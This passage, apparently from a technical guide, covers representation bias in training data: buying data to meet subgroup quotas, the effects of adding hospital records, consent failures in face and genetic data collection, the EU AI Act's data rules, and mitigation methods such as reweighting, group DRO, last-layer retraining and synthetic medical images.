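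Nargesian and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. For each unfilled group, they divide each source's price by the group's share of that source, which gives the expected cost of one useful record. They then find the source where this cost is lowest for each group. The group whose lowest cost is highest comes first, and they buy from its lowest-cost source. In the example, the lowest costs are 7.5 for women and 2.5 for men, so the developer starts with women and buys from source B. These purchases tend to bring in records from common groups too.

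Pursuing the rarest group first can cost more than pursuing a common group first. *Data distribution tailoring revisited* (Chang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally priced sources. A rare group makes up 40% of the first source and 10% of the second, and a common group makes up the rest of each. A developer who needs one record from the rare group and 11 from the common group makes 13.06 purchases on average when pursuing the rare group first, and 13.01 when pursuing the common group first.

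Chang and colleagues improve the shortcut by multiplying each group's cost per useful record by the number of records still needed from that group. In this example, the developer starts with the common group. If the rare record has not turned up by the time only two common records are missing, the developer switches to the rare group. This takes about 12.8 purchases on average, which is only a small saving here, but the rule is almost as simple as the old one.

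Data buyers often don't know a source's demographic mix in advance. They can learn it as they buy by sometimes choosing a source at random and otherwise using the one that looks best so far. Chang and colleagues choose at random less often over time, because learning about a source helps most when many purchases remain.

A developer may also be able to accept an imperfect mix. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) combines cheap, skewed sources to get as much useful information as possible for the budget, without requiring the closest match to the target proportions.

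### When added records make a model worse

Quota-based methods count a woman's record from source A the same as one from source B. This can be a serious mistake in medicine, because hospitals differ in whom they treat, what they measure and how they record it.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested how combining data from different hospitals affects models that predict deaths in intensive care. They trained the models using 1,500 records from each of 12 US hospitals and tested each model on 400 patients from the hospital where it was meant to be used. Adding records from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

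They also looked for a way to choose sources in advance. They trained a classifier to tell which of two hospitals a record came from. If it could hardly do better than guessing, the hospitals were similar, and if it nearly always succeeded, they were very different. For hospital 199, the choice of extra hospitals decided whether tripling or quadrupling the sources helped:

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUROC |
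|---|---|
| Its own records only | 0.842 |
| + three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| + a mixture from all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| + three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

Similarity is only a rough guide to how well a model trained at one hospital will work at another. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation was about 0.3 in magnitude. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and race distributions did not significantly predict how well the model worked.

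Extra data can cause harm by changing how common the outcome is in the training data. Suppose 8% of a hospital's patients die, and it adds three times as many records from hospitals where 2% die. The death rate in the training data falls to 3.5%. Unless the model can tell the hospitals apart, it may underestimate the risk for the first hospital's patients. Death rates at the real hospitals also differed, with 1.9% at one and 5–10% at others.

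Results for small groups were erratic. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83%. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered it from 75% to 50%, even though overall AUROC improved. Hospital 199's patients were 96% White, and a random test set of 400 would include only about seven Black patients, so a few changed predictions could explain the drop.

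*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a later study of the same 12 hospitals, tested three common ways to choose a data source for a particular racial group: the group's share of the new source, the number of its members there, and the similarity between the two hospitals' patients from that group. None of these reliably predicted whether accuracy for the group would improve. At hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital raised accuracy for Black and White patients but nearly always lowered it for those recorded as "Other".

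Tan and colleagues also tried calibrating each model's predicted risks after training. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added the best, middle or worst available source for each group:

| Group | Calibrated? | Best source | Middle source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
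| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

They conclude that combining a well-chosen source with calibration generally works best. The table clearly supports this only for White patients. For the other two groups, calibration made the worst outcome worse, perhaps because the 200 records used for it included so few patients from those groups. The "best" column also looks better than it should, because the researchers identified the best source after seeing the results.

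Changes in accuracy did track the gap between the fraction of a group's patients whom the model predicted would die and the fraction who did. When an added source narrowed this gap, accuracy for the group tended to rise. Part of that link is arithmetic. If 8% of patients die and a model predicts death for 2%, it must be wrong about at least 6% of all patients. But a narrow gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can predict the right number of deaths and pick the wrong patients.

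Developers should test each new data source by training the model with and without it, then comparing the results for each subgroup on patients from the hospital where the model will be used. They should also record each example's source so that they can remove a harmful source later.

### A dataset that its speakers control

Buying more data does little for people whose language hardly appears in any existing collection. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a competition in 2018 to collect recordings from Māori speakers. About 2,500 people read more than 200,000 phrases aloud in ten days. This produced roughly 300 hours of recordings with matching text, enough to train a speech recogniser that Te Hiku reported to be about 86% accurate.

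The competition was cheap because volunteers did the reading, but it relied on trust that Te Hiku had built in the community over decades, which an outside company could not have bought. Turning the recordings into lasting tools cost more, and New Zealand's government later committed NZ$13 million over seven years to Te Hiku's wider language project.

Te Hiku wrote a licence for the recordings based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, instead of releasing them for anyone to use. Under the licence, it looks after the data on behalf of the people who gave them and grants access for uses that benefit Māori. This gives a speaker who agrees to help preserve the language some protection against an unrelated company using the recording for surveillance.

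This control has limits. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on web audio, including more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori, so a company could build a Māori tool without Te Hiku's recordings or permission. Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check the data. People also sound different when reading short phrases than when talking to one another, and an average accuracy of 86% does not show how well the system works for elders, children or speakers of a particular dialect.

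### Collection that harmed the people it was meant to include

Some companies have tried to fill gaps in their datasets by taking data from people who did not understand or had not agreed to its use. In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported on workers hired by Randstad, a staffing agency, to collect face scans for Google. Google wanted its phones' face-unlock feature to work for people with darker skin. Former workers said their managers had told them to seek out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and to offer them $5 gift cards. Some said they had been told to describe the scan as a game and to hide that they were recording. Google suspended the collection and began an investigation.

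The people scanned may have been counted as "consenting participants" in a dataset, but someone who thinks they are playing a game has not consented to a face scan. An offer of five dollars also puts more pressure on a homeless person than on an office worker. Despite these problems, the collection would have seemed successful if judged only by the number of darker-skinned faces.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of descriptions of about a million faces, including measurements of facial features, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where photographers had published them under licences that allowed reuse. In March, NBC News reported that IBM had not told the photographers or the people in the pictures, and that getting a photograph removed was difficult. Illinois residents later sued under the state's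 biometric privacy law.

A photographer's copyright licence sets out how others may use a photograph, but it is not evidence that the person pictured agreed to have their face measured. Xiang and colleagues note that many dataset developers still confuse this licence with consent.

Even when people give proper consent, researchers can violate it later by using the data for another purpose. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migration, which conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. Such cases also worsen representation bias by giving members of a small group good reason to refuse the next study.

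### Inclusion and surveillance

Even with full consent, collecting more data from a group can expose it to more surveillance. If face recognition becomes more accurate for a persecuted minority, the government persecuting it can identify its members more reliably. Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more data from certain marginalised groups can worsen their "hypervisibility", the excessive scrutiny they already face. Bergman and colleagues list the conflict between surveillance and people's expectations of privacy among the limits of representative datasets.

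Leaving a group out of training data also harms its members, and it does not protect them from surveillance. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture of a shoplifter. A shortage of Black faces in the training data could only have made the search less accurate; it would not have stopped the police from running it.

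The case for collecting more data is strongest when the people in it will benefit from an accurate system and can refuse to use it. Patients with darker skin gain if a model detects their skin cancer, and someone who dislikes face unlock can type a passcode. When police search with face recognition, better data reduces wrongful matches but also makes it easier to track people, who can't opt out. Whether police should have such a system is a question for the law, however representative the training data is.

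FHIBE's terms, which forbid using the images to evaluate law enforcement tools, show how hard it is to avoid both harms. The terms prevent developers from using participants' faces to improve police systems, but they also prevent an independent auditor from using them to check whether a police system misidentifies women with darker skin. Collecting data only for testing is a partial compromise, since a test set usually needs far fewer people than a training set.

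### What EU law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for the data used in "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or form part of many medical devices. Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements even if no single dataset does.

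Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the place and setting of use, so records from Boston might not be enough for a hospital in Lisbon. Under Article 10(2), providers must check their data for gaps and for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to reduce those biases. The Act sets no representation rate or minimum number of examples, so providers have to justify their own choices.

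Checking for bias often requires sensitive information. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other matters, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Age and sex are not on that list, but the GDPR's other rules still apply to them.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process these special categories where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet all of these conditions:

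- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects people's privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other organisation receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
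- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

This permission would help a company check a hiring model for ethnic bias. It would not let the company build a general database of applicants' ethnicity, and the ban on sharing makes it hard to send the data to an outside auditor.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in COM(2025) 836, part of its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 4a would replace Article 10(5) and extend the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems developed by others. It would also require the processing to be "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary".

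The proposal would delay the high-risk rules as well. Under the 2024 text, Article 10 applies from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Which dates apply depends on whether the amendment has become law and in what form, which providers can check in the EU's Official Journal. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

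### What a dataset's documentation should state

Developers who take over someone else's dataset need to know how its creators collected it to judge whom it represents. For health data, the fullest guidance comes from STANDING Together, an international project involving more than 350 people from 58 countries. *Tackling Algorithmic Bias and Promoting Transparency in Health Datasets*, published by Alderman and colleagues in December 2024, presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them.

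The project asks dataset creators to describe who is in the data and who is missing, how they assigned people to categories, and which biases they know of or suspect. It asks developers to decide in advance which groups may be at risk of harm where they will use a model, then report its performance for those groups. The relevant groups can differ between uses. For example, skin tone matters greatly for a model that analyzes skin photographs but may matter much less for one that analyzes X-rays.

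The recommendations are voluntary, and documenting a gap in a dataset does not supply the missing data. But if a hospital knows that a model's training data included only 12 patients over 80, it can test the model on its own older patients before using it.

FHIBE's datasheet shows how the same approach works outside medicine. It answers a standard list of questions about why and how Sony AI made the dataset. Drawing on both, good documentation would state:

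| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the creators made the data for, and which uses they forbid |
| People | The number in each subgroup, including combinations of attributes, and how far this differs from the target |
| Exclusions | Who could not take part, and who dropped out or was removed during checks |
| Attributes | Who recorded each one, with which options, and how many answers are missing |
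| Labels | Who or what supplied them, and how often independent labellers agreed |
| Sources | The place, date, equipment and institution behind each record |
| Consent | What people agreed to, what they were paid, and what happens if they withdraw |
| Changes | The version number, and what the creators have added, removed or corrected |

Publishing some personal details can expose participants. If a dataset has one pregnant participant from a small town, publishing her age, ancestry and pregnancy could identify her. Sony AI collected disability and pregnancy status but published only totals. These show how many disabled or pregnant people took part, but a tester can't use them to measure a model's accuracy for those groups.

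## Making do with the data already held

A developer who can't collect more records can still change how a model trains on the existing ones, or add artificial ones. The options require different information:

| Method | What the developer does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Counts each example from a scarce group more heavily | Group labels for all training examples, and population shares |
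| Resampling | Repeats examples from small groups or discards examples from large ones | Group labels for all training examples |
| Group DRO | Trains for the group with the highest error | Group labels for all training examples |
| Last-layer retraining | Refits the end of a finished network on balanced data | Group labels for a smaller, separate set |
| Synthetic examples | Adds artificial records of the scarce group | A generator that has learned what the group looks like |

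Group labels can come from metadata or, less reliably, from subgroup discovery.

### Weighting and resampling

Weighting multiplies the loss on each example (the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction) by its group's population share divided by its allocation. Training then minimises this sum over all n examples:

(1 / n) × Σ (γ / α) × loss

A group with allocation α has αn examples, so its weights add up to γn, which is its proper share of the total.

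Suppose a group makes up 10% of the target population but supplies only 50 of 10,000 training records. Each of its records gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.005 = 20, and every other record gets 0.90 / 0.995, or about 0.9. The 50 records then count as 1,000 and the other 9,950 count as 9,000. If the model's error rate is 30% for this group and 10% for everyone else, the unweighted average is 10.1% and the weighted average is 12%, which is the error rate for the target population.

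The group's own figure still comes from 50 people, so its 95% margin of error stays at about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 different people, the margin would be under three points.

Weights also do little for a network that fits every training example, because 20 times a loss of zero is still zero. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) explains that weighting then works only if something prevents a perfect fit, such as early stopping or a penalty on large values inside the network.

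Resampling changes how often each example appears in training. Drawing a scarce group's examples more often has the same effect, on average, as weighting them more heavily. The alternative is to discard examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

### Training for the worst group

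Group DRO, introduced earlier, ignores population shares. Its objective is:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

In practice, group DRO gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high. Sagawa and colleagues found that this method too failed in large networks that fitted all the training data, because every group's training loss was then close to zero. With early stopping or a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy improved by 10 to 40 percentage points on their three datasets.

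Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model sorts into toxic and non-toxic. They also included Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a model briefly, then trains another on data in which the first model's mistakes appear many times. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
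|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Drawing small groups more often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding from large groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding examples averaged 82.2%, against 81.3% for group DRO, and each pass through the data took about 5 minutes instead of 39. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its misleading words appear in only a small part of the data, so full balancing discards too much data to remove a mild shortcut.

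Group labels mattered most for choosing between finished models. The researchers trained many versions with each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. Using labels only to pick the best ordinary model improved worst-group accuracy about twice as much as switching from ordinary training to group DRO. In the comparisons in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even methods designed to work without group labels still used them to select the final model. A developer who can label only a few hundred examples should probably start with the validation set.

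### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network combines the numbers in an embedding into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks that rely on a shortcut often learn the right features too, but give them too little weight in this layer. When they tested a network trained on Waterbirds with birds against a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

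They therefore kept the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer on a small, separate set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy was close to that of group DRO:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

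Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The gains also depend on how well ordinary training performs. It scored 46.9% on CelebA here but 79.7% when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it for the worst group.

Later researchers reported improvements even when the retraining set had the same shortages as the training set, which would have meant the method needed almost no extra data or computing. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by controlling the balance of both sets. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. The method saves computing time and labels, but it still needs enough examples of the scarce group to make up a balanced set.

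Waterbirds is also a favourable case because the network can learn what a gull looks like from gulls on water and apply that to gulls on land. If a disease looks different on darker skin, a network trained on lighter skin may have no suitable features for a new last layer to use. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and report better results from retraining on features from every layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

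Recent tests broadly confirm the results on standard datasets. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 85.1% on CelebA for last-layer retraining, near the original 88.3%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that group DRO usually corrected shortcuts more fully than last-layer retraining but took longer. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about half but lowered it somewhat on the majority.

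### Patient records and medical images

These benchmarks contain a strong shortcut that fails for known groups. Hospital records often lack one, and the same methods have helped much less there. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three collections of US patient records, the largest covering 212,140 people, to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, and tried equal sampling, separate models, choosing the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of group DRO.

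These methods rarely did better for any group than ordinary training on everyone's records. In one exception, equal sampling made predicted risks of death more accurate for Black patients, who made up 4% of the largest collection. The general result fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that a group's allocation matters little when the model represents the group's members much like everyone else.

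Group DRO has a particular difficulty with such data because a group's loss depends on how common the outcome is. In the largest collection, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that simply predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have an average loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Group DRO would concentrate on older patients even if the model ranked patients equally well in both groups. One of the five versions subtracts this built-in difference. It harmed younger patients' results the least but still did not beat ordinary training.

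Pfohl and colleagues caution that their datasets were large, so they may have missed benefits that would appear in small or very unbalanced ones. If ordinary training doesn't give good enough results, they recommend collecting more records from the group or recording additional features.

A newer comparison looks more favourable, partly because it uses a different measure. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) scored gaps between groups at the cut-off a doctor would use. If sensitivity is 60% in one group and 80% in another, and false-alarm rates are 10% and 20%, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.5. The gap score is 1 minus their average, here 0.375. A score of 0 would mean both rates are the same in the two groups.

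| Method | Gap score, 3,300 eye scans | Change in AUROC | Gap score, 82,282 chest X-rays | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | | 0.254 | |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| JTT | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Kurian and colleagues' method | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

(The 0.254 is the average of the published scores for age, race and sex.) Every method narrowed the gaps and slightly worsened the overall ranking of patients. That is compatible with Pfohl and colleagues' results, since a gap can narrow without any group getting better predictions. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing demographic shortcuts reduced gaps on data like the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to data from elsewhere.

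### Why the choice of groups can make a model worse

All the methods so far depend on how the developer divides people into groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that the obvious choice, balancing the groups between which the model shows a gap, can backfire.

Researchers built datasets with a shortcut that was more reliable for some people than for others. In one, a network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and patients with fluid usually had a pacemaker and those without it usually did not. This pattern held for 95% of X-rays from one sex and 80% from the other. On test data without the pattern, the network's accuracy fell from 90% to 66%. On data like the training set, accuracy differed between the sexes by nearly 12 points, so a developer might well have decided to balance the data by sex.

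One study tried four methods, including group DRO and resampling, on four datasets. Grouping people by the attribute that showed a performance gap (sex, in the X-rays) gave worse results than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. Across all groupings, the effect of resampling or group DRO on AUROC ranged from a gain of more than 0.07 to a loss of about 0.08. Random grouping usually made results worse too.

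Suppose the 95% figure applies to men, and 80% of women's X-rays fit the pattern. Giving women's X-rays more weight multiplies the weight of those that fit the pattern and those that break it by the same number, so the share that fits is still 80%. To weaken the shortcut, the developer has to give more weight to the X-rays that break the pattern, which requires grouping X-rays by the combination of disease and pacemaker. The table shows how much of the pattern remains when each group gets equal weight. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the test data.

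| Groups given equal weight | Men who fit the pattern | Women who fit the pattern | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 0.527 |
| Sex | 95% | 80% | 0.527 |
| Disease and pacemaker | 73% | 36% | 0.113 |
| Disease, pacemaker and sex | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Models tended to do better with groupings that could reach a lower divergence, and the strength of this correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 across datasets and methods. Balancing by sex alone was therefore not the best way to help the worse-served sex. Averaged over group DRO and resampling, accuracy for the worse-served group was 78% when the researchers balanced by label and shortcut, 71% with no correction, and 69% when they balanced by the attribute that showed the gap.

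The same problem seems to have occurred with real X-rays. Balancing by sex did not close the gaps that Weng and colleagues studied. According to Alloula and colleagues, later work by Olesen and others found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires appeared at different rates in men and women, and that the gap disappeared once the test data were balanced for these devices.

A developer who suspects a shortcut doesn't need perfect labels for it. In experiments, results barely worsened until more than 10% of the group labels were wrong. Splitting the groups more finely did no harm either, which is useful when several attributes might be responsible. But the experiments covered only shortcuts, and the researchers knew what the shortcut was. They advise investigating a model's errors before doing any balancing.

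### Synthetic examples

Weighting repeats the same few people, so a generator that could produce records of new people would be valuable. The simplest generators can't do this. SMOTE, a common method for tables of records, creates a new record between two similar real ones. From patients aged 82 and 86, it can create one aged 84 but not one aged 95.

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step, to produce medical images with a chosen diagnosis and, in some tests, a chosen sex or hospital. They then trained a diagnostic model on the real and generated images together. For chest X-rays, average AUROC at an unfamiliar institution rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.

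For skin conditions, researchers limited one sex to at most 100 training images. Adding synthetic images raised the model's sensitivity to dangerous conditions by 27.3% on data from the same source and by 63.5% on images from Australia. For slides of lymph-node tissue, synthetic images raised accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% compared with training without added variation, but by only 3.2% compared with making simple random changes to the colours of real slides. Developers should try such colour changes before building a model to generate synthetic images.

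### Where the generator learned about the missing group

The gain on skin images was probably large because the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia. An earlier version of the study, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), reports that the sex that was scarce in the training data was overrepresented in the Australian images. The generator could have learned about the underrepresented patients from real images of them that lacked only a diagnosis. That is a good use of unlabelled data, but it isn't evidence that a generator can do without such images. The chest X-ray generator did not train on images from the second institution, so its gain can't have come from them.

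A generator can also combine features from different groups in its training data. If it was trained on images of many healthy older patients and many younger patients with pneumonia, it may produce a convincing image of an older patient with pneumonia. This fails when the disease looks different in the scarce group. Melanoma in people with darker skin often appears on the soles or under the nails, and a generator trained mostly on images of melanoma on pale skin could get both the appearance and the location wrong.

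The rarest groups may have few examples to combine. In MIMIC-CXR, a large chest X-ray collection, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports only 47 to 92 training images, from 26 to 48 patients, in the smallest combinations of age, sex and race. Many of these combinations had no examples of some rare diseases. A generator trained on 26 patients can produce many variations of their images without showing how other patients in the group would differ, and it may reduce the group's variety further by favouring typical cases.

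In tests, adding images from an ordinary generator has sometimes widened the gaps between groups. *FairGen* (2026) added images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to three medical datasets. A measure of the spread in accuracy between groups rose from 0.36 to 0.41 for skin images and fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for chest X-rays. The paper's own generator, tuned to serve groups more equally, narrowed the gaps. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) found that training on synthetic X-rays before real ones improved results for every demographic group, but the gap between groups defined by sex and race on MIMIC-CXR stayed at 0.149.

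The order of training may matter a great deal. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated 40,000 chest CT images (slices), with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and COVID-19 status. They scored classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

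| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Smaller balanced set of real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Mixing the synthetic slices with only 500 real ones made results worse, and mixing began to help at about 20,000 real slices. If a model trains on synthetic slices first, later training on real ones can correct the errors it learned from the generator.

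Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last row as a hundredfold reduction in the real data needed, but the generator had learned from 62,829 other real slices with known diagnoses. They did not report training a classifier directly on those slices, which would have been a fairer comparison. From their description of the data split, they also appear to have tested the classifiers on the patients whose scans had trained the generator, which could have inflated the scores. The generator was also poor at showing age. A separate classifier recognised the intended age group in only 33–37% of the synthetic slices, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five groups. Many of the "over 80" slices may therefore have added little about people over 80.

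### Review by people who know the subject

Generated records can also be impossible. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts*, give the example of a patient with severe obesity and a body mass index below 18, which is in the underweight range. They also warn that a generator left to copy the statistics of the original data can preserve its shortages.

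One proposal is to involve experts at several points in generating new records. Beforehand, a doctor could ask for records of 50 diabetic patients aged 50 to 60 with high cholesterol and high blood pressure, and set limits on each value. Afterwards, the doctor could remove implausible records, correct others, and examine those where the model's prediction is least confident. Five healthcare experts helped to design a prototype and liked the idea, but nobody has yet used it to test whether the review improves a model.

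Reviewing images takes a lot of expert time. Ktena and colleagues showed 488 synthetic skin images to dermatologists, who judged only half good enough to diagnose. The dermatologists' leading diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about as often as dermatologists agreed with each other on real images (54%).

An expert reviewing synthetic records one at a time can miss that hundreds of realistic ones resemble the same few patients. The skin dataset had fewer than 50 real examples of melanoma, and experts had labelled only five images with high confidence. Ktena and colleagues therefore showed synthetic melanomas beside the most similar real images, which lets a reviewer see how much the generator has added.
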